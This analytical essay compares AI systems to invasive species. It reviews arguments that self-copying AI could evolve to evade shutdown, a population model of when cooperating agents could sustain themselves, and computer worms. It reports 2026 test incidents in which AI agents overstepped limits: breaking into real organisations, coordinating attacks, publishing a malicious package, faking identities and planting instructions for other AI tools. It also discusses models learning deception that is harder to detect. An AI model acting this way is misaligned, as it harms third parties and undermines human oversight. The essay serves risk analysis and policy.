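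They also argue that imperfect control of copying selects for programs that escape it. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, compares this with bacteria evolving resistance to antibiotics. Suppose that a million copies of a program are running, and 100 of them carry a change that helps them evade shutdown. Each attempt to remove the program catches 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of the altered ones. If both kinds multiply equally fast between attempts, the altered copies make up about 0.5% of the survivors after one attempt, 20% after two and 93% after three.

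Attempts to remove an AI system select for resistant copies only if some copies already have a change that helps them survive, or have time to acquire one, and if the survivors can rebuild their numbers between attempts. Most attempts to eradicate rats from islands have succeeded because they killed every rat before the population could recover. Selection is therefore a stronger objection to slow or repeated partial removal than to quick, thorough removal.

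People have kept control of farm animals for thousands of years, but Müller's team doubts that this experience applies to AI. Farmers mostly selected for traits such as milk or wool, which did not affect whether an animal could escape. AI developers select for intelligence, which may make a system better at deceiving people and escaping from them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research adds that an organism can do great harm without being clever, as the rabies virus does when it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. The centre also predicts that any efficient self-copying system will eventually take resources that people need to survive. This doesn't follow from self-copying alone, since most introduced species have settled without causing any recorded extinction.

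TechRadar's headline was *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*. The abstract and the institute's statement use parasites, viruses, bacteria and pests as examples, and neither contains the phrase "invasive species". Those examples suit an argument about evolution better than rats do, because ship rats didn't need to evolve on Big South Cape before exterminating the island's snipe.

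### Domesticated or feral

The philosopher Maarten Boudry is the main critic of this argument. He and Simon Friederich had already answered Hendrycks in *The Selfish Machine*. They accepted that AI systems could be a grave danger if they reproduced without human supervision, but denied that competition between companies amounts to such reproduction. Boudry applied the same reasoning to Müller's team in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, May 2026) and in a letter published in PNAS that July.

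Boudry's argument depends on who controls reproduction. An article from Human Progress explains that an animal is domesticated if people decide which individuals mate, and feral if it escapes and regains its autonomy. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated. Boudry considers present AI systems thoroughly domesticated because people choose which ones to train further, copy and sell. Even in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent's chance of having successors depends largely on its scores in two sets of programming exercises that people chose.

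Müller's team had anticipated part of this objection. Anyone can copy and alter a model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces. A company may select for obedience, but a social media platform may then select for whatever keeps people online, and criminals for skill at breaking into computers. Boudry replies that these groups are breeders too. Thousands of farmers and dog owners with different tastes produced today's crops and breeds without a central plan, and he argues that similarly varied preferences among those who shape AI make it less likely that all systems will develop in the same dangerous direction.

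He is right that this is not blind selection, but breeding programs for harmful traits could still make a later escape worse. If a criminal selects a program for its ability to evade security software and then loses control of it, the program is already well suited to surviving on its own. People likewise chose the mongoose and the rosy wolfsnail for their appetite.

The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller's team says language models already show some skill at it. Boudry thinks this is mostly imitation, because a model trained on human writing will produce deceptive text when the situation calls for it, much as it would write love letters in a romance. He adds that developers retrain models that deceive, so deceptive models do worse than honest ones. But developers can only train against the deception they notice, so retraining may favour models whose deception is harder to detect.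 Testers face the same problem as exterminators, whose control of copying is also imperfect.

Boudry also denies that a more capable system must be harder to control, citing chess computers, which play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to switch off than they were decades ago. This example shows that skill alone doesn't make a system try to escape. It is weaker evidence about agents that write software and use the internet, because a chess program can only choose moves.

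He doesn't think AI will stay domesticated forever. He finds it plausible that self-copying systems will one day get loose, by accident or because someone releases them, and agrees that they would probably be very hard to eliminate. He then expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and security software, which has gone on for decades without a truly catastrophic result. In support, he observes that parasites rarely drive their hosts extinct and predators rarely kill all their prey.

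That is a fair description of killers that depend on a single victim, but not of those that had something else to live on, as the rats did. Whether Boudry's reassurance applies to AI therefore depends on how much a population of AI systems would need people, and we can't learn that from the biological record.

Domestic animals can also go feral very quickly. The cats that people brought to Marion Island could live on seabirds without a long period of blind selection, because domestic cats can already hunt.

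### The reply, and a call for thresholds

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry quote Boudry's letter as calling their estimate of how close the danger is "overstated". They answer first with the precautionary principle. The 1992 Rio Declaration, an international agreement, states that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. The reply goes further and says that the only acceptable course is to prepare for the worst outcome that experts think possible. The declaration doesn't require this, since its condition that measures be cost-effective leaves room to ask how likely the outcome is and how much the precautions would cost.

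Their argument about testing is stronger. As AI systems become more complex, people have to judge them by how they behave, because nobody can read their inner workings well enough to rule out a fault. Suppose a system fails disastrously in one of every 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of seeing no failures, but if customers then use it ten million times, it will fail about 100 times. Controlling every copy of a system therefore doesn't prevent a developer from approving a dangerous one.

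The two sides had also argued over the original paper's warning of a "Wuhan moment" for evolvable AI. Boudry objected that the virus behind COVID-19 came from a lineage with a very long history of natural selection in bats and other animals, whereas AI systems have existed only briefly and people have bred them throughout that time. Müller and colleagues accept that evolvable AI may still be at an early stage. They meant that people knew before the pandemic how a new animal virus could reach humans, and that stricter rules could have made this less likely. So the disagreement is now mostly about timing and how much evidence should come before regulation. Boudry himself thinks governments should probably ban AI agents that replicate in the wild.

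The authors of the original paper want people to keep complete, central control over the reproduction of AI systems. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague to enforce. A regulator needs to know when a particular system has crossed from one to the other. They propose that developers check for five properties:

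| Property | What an assessor would look for |
|---|---|
| Replication | the system can start new copies or instances by itself |
| Inheritance | prompts, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next |
| Variation | the system can rewrite, retrain or merge parts of itself |
| Selection | rewards, sales, survival or evasion of controls favour some versions |
| Access | the system can use browsers, cloud computers, robots or an institution's procedures |

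Developers of high-impact systems would also record which earlier versions each system came from, so that an investigator could trace a harmful trait back through them. Before release, a system would have to meet conditions such as not acquiring cloud computers or deploying itself without supervision, and pass tests of whether people can still shut it down.

These rules would be easier to audit than a general warning, but most of them are prohibitions rather than measured thresholds. None of them sets the amount of copying or the number of agents at which a population could sustain itself.

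### A population model of AI agents

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, treat the spread of AI agents as a problem in population growth. They define an agent as an active AI system that can help add more agents. Copied files that nobody is running don't count, and neither does a program that merely moves to another machine. Existing agents might add to the population by stealing computing resources and starting new copies, or by recruiting agents that are already running. Agents leave the population when their computing budget runs out, they lose access, or someone detects them and shuts them down.

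If the agents work together on each attempt to add more, the expected number N changes according to

τ dN/dt = N[κp(N) − μ]

where τ is the average length of an attempt, p(N) is the probability that a joint attempt by N agents succeeds, κ is the average number of agents that a success adds for each existing one, and μ is the fraction of agents lost in the same time. The population grows when κp(N) is greater than μ, so the break-even success rate is μ/κ. If κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, the agents must succeed in 0.1/0.5 = 20% of their attempts.

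Without cooperation, each agent has its own success rate q, which replaces p(N), so the number of agents doesn't affect the population's growth rate. If q is 5%, a population with these values of κ and μ shrinks by 7.5% per attempt whether it starts with ten agents or 10,000.

Cooperation changes this because a larger group can search for more ways to succeed and share what it finds. Crawley and Tanaka picture the search as a tree in which every further step multiplies the number of possible paths by B. They assume that each step deeper also resolves a constant fraction ρ of the attempts that would otherwise fail. The work needed therefore rises exponentially with depth, and the chance of failure falls slowly as agents join:

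p(N) = 1 − (1 − p(1))N^(−β)

where p(1) is the success rate of one agent and β = ρ/ln B measures how much cooperation helps. If p(1) is 0.05 and β is 0.05, then p(N) = 1 − 0.95N^(−0.05), and doubling the number of agents reduces the failure rate by only about 3%. That is still enough to turn decline into growth.

| Agents | Success rate of a joint attempt | Expected change in numbers per attempt |
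|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | −7.5% |
| 10 | 15.3% | −2.3% |
| 31 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 100 | 24.5% | +2.3% |
| 1,000 | 32.7% | +6.4% |
| 10,000 | 40.1% | +10.0% |

A single agent dies out, a group of about 31 breaks even, and a larger group grows. This is a strong Allee effect, like that of the seabird colony that shrinks when it has fewer than 6,000 pairs. A developer who tested ten of these agents would correctly find that they could not sustain themselves, but would be wrong to assume the same of a thousand. Crawley and Tanaka give an example with different values in which 16 agents decline and about 463 break even. Sixteen is also the largest group in OpenAI's published results for agents on security-related tasks, although the company has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem.

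The threshold also falls quickly as individual agents improve. If p(1) rises from 5% to 15% in the example above, the break-even population drops from 31 agents to between three and four, and at 20% one agent is enough.

### How far to trust the model

Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and don't claim that any current population of agents is near a threshold. The threshold depends heavily on β, which nobody has measured for the task in question. They estimated it instead from tests in which groups of one, four and 16 agents tried to exploit known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With everything else in the example unchanged, those values give thresholds from 12 agents to about 970. Each estimate comes from only three group sizes, and finding a way into a computer is only part of establishing a new agent there.

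The model also holds the fraction of agents lost constant, although a large population would probably attract more attention. Suppose losses start at 10% per attempt and rise by one percentage point for every hundred agents. The population in the example then grows only while it has between about 38 and 530 members. Above that, people remove agents faster than the rest can add them. Losses could also fall as the population grows, if a large group helps its members to hide or overwhelms the people looking for them.

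The basic model also assumes that computers never run out. If there is room for only 1,000 agents, and κ falls in proportion to the room they fill, the example population grows only when it has between about 38 and 300 agents. So takeoff in the model doesn't have to mean unlimited growth, just as rats that overrun an island are limited by its size. But a population may still do serious harm before it reaches its limit.

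Crawley and Tanaka examine some other limits. When agents in their model get in one another's way, so that very large groups achieve less, their example population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents. If a communication bottleneck stops extra agents from adding anything, there may be no population size at which growth begins.

Chance makes survival harder than the equation implies. Suppose each joint attempt succeeds or fails for everyone at once. With the values used here, a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure multiplies it by 0.9. At the break-even rate, the agents succeed once in every five attempts on average. But one success and four failures multiply the population by 1.4 × 0.9⁴ = 0.92, an 8% decline. A few lucky populations that grow very large keep the average steady while most decline. A typical population needs a success rate of about 24% to maintain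 its size, which takes about 83 agents rather than 31.

A threshold can also help people trying to remove the agents. In the example, if they shut down 99% of a population of 1,000, the remaining ten are too few to recover. Rats, by contrast, can recover from such a kill, because each pair breeds just as well without the others. The threshold stops helping once a single agent can sustain itself, or if outsiders can supply new agents to the survivors.

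Crawley and Tanaka recommend "population pacing", in which developers gradually increase the number of cooperating agents in controlled environments and measure how their success rate changes. Developers would have to re-estimate the threshold for every new model. This is sensible, but it can't remove the uncertainty. Developers who stay well below the threshold have to guess where it is from a slowly rising curve, and those who test close to it rely on the test environment to contain the agents.

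### Copying in tests and recruitment in practice

Müller and colleagues cite two sets of experiments as evidence that the danger is near. In 2025 researchers reported that AI systems had replicated themselves without being explicitly told to. In 2026 another team reported that language models had made unauthorised copies of themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. According to the reply, neither ability evolved, though either could allow evolution to begin.

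These results show that AI systems can copy themselves in tests, and without that ability they would be a poor match for rats. But a copy made in a test resembles a rat that has just come ashore, and many such rats, like the ones on St Paul, leave no descendants. A test of copying gives some idea of the success rate in the model, but little indication of how many further copies each one would make or how soon someone would remove it. According to Crawley and Tanaka, some newer evaluations measure whether the copy can repeat the whole task, which is a much better guide to whether copies would keep spreading.

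An incident in July 2026 showed how agents can spread a behaviour without copying themselves. While OpenAI was testing its agents' computer security skills, the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August. Crawley and Tanaka, who draw on METR's report and OpenAI's own, write that the agents created a message board inside OpenAI's infrastructure, where they shared what they had found out about security weaknesses and coordinated unauthorised attacks on other organisations' systems. Together the agents had adopted intermediate goals that OpenAI didn't intend, as a way to obtain rewards.

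Crawley and Tanaka give the incident as an example of agents recruiting others already running. They count this as population growth because an agent that joins can help recruit more. But such growth stops when no running agents are left to recruit. The incident is strong evidence that agents can coordinate in ways their developer didn't intend, but much weaker evidence that they could persist on computers the developer doesn't control.

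People may also fail to remove agents at the steady rate the model assumes. If each attempt to add agents takes six hours and nobody notices the new agents for a week, removals could stay close to zero through 28 attempts and then rise sharply. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, has warned that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over internet infrastructure through lasting networks of hijacked computers.

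### How AI systems differ from rats

A rat on an uninhabited island can survive without the ship that brought it, but an AI system needs working chips, electricity and usually a network, all of which people own and maintain. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers can't replace humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. That is a reasonable condition for replacing humanity, but a program could do great damage without meeting it. Criminals already mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, and the owners pay for the electricity. An AI population could persist in the same way until the owners noticed it and were able to remove it.

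This dependence offers some protection against the worst outcome. If AI systems needed people to run power stations and replace broken machines, they would resemble a parasite with only one host species, and their numbers would fall as human society broke down. But an epidemic can continue after the number of hosts has dropped below the level needed to sustain it, so dependence doesn't ensure that harm stops in time. The protection would also weaken as machines took over more of the maintenance.

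AI systems also differ from invasive species in that people select their traits. *Instrumental succession* argues that people are wrong to expect AI to behave like an organism, because evolution shaped organisms to reproduce, whereas engineers build AI for other purposes. This is a good reason to doubt that AI systems have an inborn drive to spread. However, if some began to copy themselves outside human control, those that copied themselves more effectively would become more common, whatever their designers had wanted. People would still have some influence over an escaped population, because its members would start with habits from their training, but nobody knows how long those habits would last.

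People can repair software much faster than an island bird can evolve a defence. Once someone finds the flaw that lets a program spread, a developer can send the same correction to millions of computers. The saddlebacks of Big South Cape had no such quick defence against rats, and Panama's frogs seem to have needed about a decade to become more resistant to the chytrid fungus Bd. But not every computer gets the correction. If owners repair 95% of a million vulnerable machines, 50,000 remain, and a program can survive on those much as a disease survives in a reservoir host.

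AI systems might also adapt deliberately. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks compares this with how bacteria acquire resistance to antibiotics by taking up genes from unrelated bacteria, without having to wait for the right mutation. A language model might go further and work out which abilities it lacks, then find or write the code for them. Any successful change could pass to every other copy at once. The decades without a catastrophe from ordinary computer viruses are only moderate evidence about AI, because people had to write most of those viruses and their improvements.

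Boudry expects obedient AI systems to hunt down the feral ones, and they could look for software flaws and write patches just as quickly. Neither rats nor birds could do this, so the history of introduced species is no guide to which side would win. Much would depend on how quickly people installed the patches, since an intruder could still break into any machine they had missed.

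## Harm from things an AI system releases

In the other version of the comparison, the AI system is the ship, and something it releases does the damage. The system doesn't have to resist shutdown or even keep running after the release. Scrapping the *Makambo* in 1918 would not have removed the rats it had brought to Lord Howe Island, and switching off an AI system would not stop a computer worm or a pathogen it had already released.

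Few people have written about unintended harm from things an AI system releases. Many researchers study how criminals or terrorists might use AI to make weapons, but that harm is intended. Two works about unintended spread come closer. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds*, from 2018, describes a scenario in which developers gradually allow useful algorithms to hide, copy and modify themselves, until they clog the internet as weeds choke a garden. Hossaini (2025), in *Modelling the Threat from AI*, argues that self-reproducing digital agents could become invasive long before any machine is superintelligent, because bacteria and insects became invasive without much intelligence.

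In both works, the AI itself multiplies. But if something that multiplies can do great harm without being clever, an AI system could cause such harm by releasing something far simpler than itself. Neither work draws this inference. Much of the case for the ship version is also inference, because its evidence comes from computer security, microbiology and the history of invasions.

### Worms that outran their makers

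A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released one of the first on 2 November 1988. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he wanted to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He meant the worm to spread widely but use so little computing time that nobody would notice.

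Before copying itself, the worm checked whether a computer already had a copy. Defenders could have exploited this by making every computer report that it did, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported a copy. He expected the extra copies to disappear whenever someone shut the computer down, typically every week or two. But he underestimated how often the copies would check the same machine. At one check a day, a computer would collect one or two extra copies in ten days, but at 100 checks a day it would collect about 140. The extra copies caused many machines to slow down or crash.

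When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing the worm. The worm had clogged the network, so the message arrived too late to help.

The audit office of the US Congress, GAO (1989), reports that many sites disconnected their computers. This stopped the worm but also cut people off from news of the repairs, which programmers at Berkeley posted late the next night. By the evening of 4 November, the worm was gone from most sites.

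Press reports said the worm had infected about 6,000 computers. Someone had taken an estimate that it reached a tenth of the machines at MIT and applied that share to the whole network of about 60,000. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 more likely, and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The losses must have exceeded the lower figure, because two government research centres alone reported $172,500.

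The worm destroyed no files, though experts told GAO that a few changes would have let it do so. The appeal court upheld Morris's conviction, ruling that the government had to prove he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage.

The NotPetya worm was built as a weapon. The White House said the Russian military launched it in June 2017 as part of an effort to destabilise Ukraine. It encrypted the data on infected machines, making the data useless. The first copies went out in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and the worm then spread through company networks. According to CNN (2018), it hit companies around the world, including the drugmaker Merck and the delivery company FedEx.

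NotPetya spread to about 200,000 computers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (2018), and the White House put the damage at billions of dollars. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) reports that the shipping company Maersk alone lost $300 million. It also cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was in Ukraine. ESET was probably counting infections rather than money, since multinational companies had several of the largest known losses.

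The NotPetya worm stopped spreading without anyone recalling it, because it disabled the machines it infected and ran out of others it could reach. Companies rebuilt their systems from backups. Microsoft had released a patch for the main flaw three months before the attack, but one unpatched computer could let the worm into a network, where it used stolen passwords to reach patched computers. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that Maersk recovered a crucial part of its network from an office in Ghana, which a power cut had taken offline before the worm could get there.

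### A worm in shared code

Programmers build software partly from packages, which are pieces of code that other people have published. JavaScript programmers get most of their packages from npm, a public registry run by GitHub. In September 2025 attackers put a worm called Shai-Hulud into some of the packages on npm.

Krebs on Security (2025) describes how a worm spread through software packages on npm. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the computer for passwords and access keys. If it found a key for publishing on npm, it added itself to as many as 20 of that developer's most popular packages and published new versions, which other developers then installed. The worm also posted the stolen keys on public web pages. People released the worm, though researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks suspected that a language model had helped to write part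 of it.

The first infected package appeared on 14 September. Two days later there were at least 187, and on 23 September *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, put the total at more than 500. GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) says the company removed more than 500 packages and blocked uploads that contained traces of the worm. Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher, told Krebs on Security that the worm could lie dormant and start spreading again if one person installed it by accident.

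Removing infected packages faster can end an outbreak by lowering the reproduction number R0, the average number of other packages each one infects. Suppose each infected package reaches an average of 0.1 developers with publishing keys before GitHub removes it, and each of those developers has 20 packages. R0 is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the outbreak grows. If GitHub removes packages three times as fast, and so cuts the number of developers reached to a third, R0 falls to about 0.7 and the outbreak dies out. GitHub can therefore stop the growth without finding every infected package at once, but it must eventually find them all to prevent a restart.

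Datadog Security Labs' *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) reports that a worm similar to the one in September took over 796 packages in November. People normally downloaded those packages more than 20 million times a week, which indicates how many computers were at risk rather than how many the worm infected.

The cryptocurrency company Trust Wallet later said that this second outbreak had probably led to the theft of about $8.5 million (The Hacker News, 2025). The worm spread by itself, but a person used a key exposed in the attack to publish a fake version of the company's browser extension.

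GitHub has since made it harder for such worms to spread. Since May 2026, developers have been able to require a person to approve each new version before anyone can install it. If 60% of the developers in the example above did this, R0 would fall from 2 to 0.8. In July, GitHub's automatic update tool began waiting three days before proposing a newly released version, to give people time to detect malicious code. Urgent security fixes are exempt.

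### What AI systems released in 2026

By 2026 AI systems were releasing malicious software themselves. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own security test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models gained unauthorised access to three real organisations' systems in six of those runs.

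One of these incidents fits the ship comparison well. In the test, the model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. It found instructions for the company's staff to install a package that didn't exist, so it published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. According to its prompt, it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

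The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The package sent the company's access credentials to the model, which used them to reach more of the company's systems. The model had not targeted this company, much as the officials who released the rosy wolfsnail had not targeted the native snails.

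Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the package copied itself. It ran where someone installed it, and PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. Shai-Hulud, by contrast, used the keys it stole to publish more copies of itself. Anthropic did not test whether the model could have released something that spread this way. It seems plausible, since human attackers had done it the year before and the model had already opened the accounts it needed for publishing.

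Early in the run, the model correctly wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and was "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the year as 2026. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though the result for the security company was the same in either case. As the developer, Anthropic has an interest in that interpretation, but it also says that the model's conduct fell short of what it wants.

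The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, disclosed a different case in August. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise for which testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safety filters. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

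In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI's staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

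Nothing multiplied by itself in these tests either. But one agent left public messages with instructions for using its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. The messages remained after the first agent's run ended, so it continued to have influence. People, rather than other agents, had started the later agents.

An agent also hid instructions where it expected other AI tools to read and obey them. Such instructions could spread like a computer worm if they told each tool to pass them on, but AISI does not report that this happened.

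Both cases show that an AI system can release something harmful while pursuing an ordinary task, without anyone asking it to attack a real target. They are much weaker evidence that it would release something that keeps spreading. Both also come from security tests, where the task was to break into systems, and an agent that books flights or writes reports has less reason to release malicious code.

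### Mirror bacteria

A computer worm needs computers, which people own and can switch off or repair, but a living organism would not have this limit. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made.

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had worked towards making one. They thought success was at least a decade away and would need large investments and technical advances.

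They worried that other living things might have little defence. Immune systems and digestive enzymes often work by fitting the shape of a molecule, and a mirror-image molecule may not fit. In experiments, enzymes break down mirror-image proteins poorly, and these proteins often provoke a weak immune response. People, animals and plants might therefore all be naive hosts, a far wider range of species than the frogs exposed to Bd. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

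The same mismatch could protect mirror bacteria in soil and water. Viruses and microscopic predators kill many ordinary bacteria, but most of them might be unable to infect or digest mirror bacteria. Suppose ordinary bacteria grow at a rate of 1.00 a day and are killed at a rate of 0.99, so their population barely increases. A population of mirror bacteria that grew at only 0.20 a day but died at 0.05 would double every 4.6 days. Soil, water and any tolerant hosts would then act as reservoirs.

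One objection is that mirror bacteria would struggle to find food, since most nutrients made by living things would also have the wrong shape for them. Adamala and colleagues replied that some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form, and that certain bacteria can live on a limited diet. The dispute is therefore about whether growth would exceed losses. If the bacterium in the example grew at 0.04 a day instead of 0.20, it would die out. Nobody has measured the growth or loss rate, because mirror bacteria do not exist.

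Another objection is that to cause disease, a microbe must not only escape the immune system but also get into a body and find enough to eat there. Some of the body's defences, such as the skin, don't depend on the shape of a molecule. Ordinary bacteria would also compete with a newcomer, and most organisms that arrive in a new place fail to establish themselves. These are good reasons to doubt that a disaster would be certain, but they do less to justify making the organism, because the only full test would require creating it.

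Adamala and colleagues recommended that nobody make mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They did not oppose research on individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce and may be useful as drugs.

The warning was about human research and did not depend on AI. No AI system has made a mirror bacterium, and a system that only writes text or code could not make one by itself. It would need a laboratory, materials and people or robots working over a long period. AI might shorten that period by helping with design and planning, but this is an inference about future systems. Because the project would need a laboratory, people would also have many chances to stop it, whereas Mythos 5 published its package within a single run.

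### Four questions about a release

Four questions help distinguish these cases. The answers for rats and Bd come from their history, and the answers for mirror bacteria come from the warning about them. Applying the questions to software is an inference from the models of invasion.

| | Does it multiply without further human acts? | Does it live on something other than what it harms? | Are its victims defenceless? | Can it be recalled? |
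|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats on an island | yes | yes, mostly on plants | often, where no land mammals lived before | sometimes, by killing every rat |
| Bd | yes | yes, on tolerant amphibians and for a time in water | many species were, though some populations have become resistant | only at a few isolated pools |
| NotPetya | yes | no, it disabled the computers it ran on | partly, because a repair existed but many owners had not installed it | no, but owners could rebuild their computers |
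| The 2026 package | no | it did not multiply, so it had no population to sustain | 15 systems ran it, but the registry detected it | yes, after about an hour, although it had already stolen credentials |
| Mirror bacteria | probably, if someone made them | possibly, in soil, water and tolerant hosts | possibly, across many species | probably not, once widespread |

The package differs from everything else in the table on the first question. A package that does not copy itself can harm only the systems that install it, and removing it stops new installations. But people can still spread it by copying it. If the AISI agent had got its code into a popular project, ordinary downloads might have carried it to many thousands of computers.

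NotPetya resembles a disease that kills its only host, because it destroyed the computers it needed to spread. That limited how long it could last, but it still did billions of dollars of damage. Shai-Hulud was closer to a disease with a reservoir host. Infected packages could keep working normally for their users, while the people whose keys the worm had stolen bore the losses. A worm of this kind can persist for longer because its carriers have less reason to notice it.

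The four questions do not cover how bad the harm would be. An organism could get the most worrying answer to all four and kill only one species of snail. The questions also treat recall as a single event, but a release may have effects that continue after it is recalled. For example, removing the 2026 package did not make the stolen credentials secret again.

### What a forecaster can take from the base rate

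A forecaster could reasonably expect what AI systems release to follow the pattern of introduced species, in which a handful of the many releases cause most of the harm. Ordinary software already shows something similar. GitHub reports that people publish more than 30,000 packages a day on npm, and that hundreds of them contain malicious code. If the number is 300 a day, that comes to about 110,000 a year, very few of which start an outbreak like Shai-Hulud.

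When harm is this concentrated, a series of harmless releases is weak evidence of safety. If each release has a 0.8% chance of causing a disaster, there is still a 45% chance that the first 100 will cause none. A forecaster can learn more by asking whether each release can multiply, what it would live on and who could stop it.

The biological rate of about eight extinctions per 1,000 settled species should not be used as a forecast for AI. It counts the loss of any native species, whereas the risk to humanity is the risk to one particular species. If every introduction had been equally likely to exterminate each of roughly two million named species, the chance for a given species would be 300/(37,000 × 2,000,000), or about four in a billion per introduction. That figure is no better as a forecast for people, who live on every continent and can organise a response, but the estimate clearly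 depends heavily on whether it covers any species or one in particular. The rate also covers only species that settled somewhere new, which the 2026 package never did.

Another difficulty is that an AI system may design what it releases, whereas ships carried rats that had already evolved to find food and breed in many habitats. Most things an AI system makes would have no such history and would probably fail outside the setting they were made for. But an AI system might design something for the place where it has to work, test it and try again. The lack of evolutionary history suggests a lower rate than in biology, while the ability to design and test suggests a higher one, and there is no good way yet to weigh them.

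Rates from AI tests differ widely. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic found unauthorised access in 6 of 141,006, or one in 23,500. The two organisations counted different things under different conditions, much as counts from islands and continents differ. Models also differed within AISI's tests, with unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs for Mythos 5 and 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The next model may behave differently again, so a rate measured this year could be out of date by the time it is used.

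Package registries could supply more useful figures than the history of introduced species can. If they recorded which packages AI systems had published, they could count how many were malicious, how many copied themselves and how far those spread before someone removed them.
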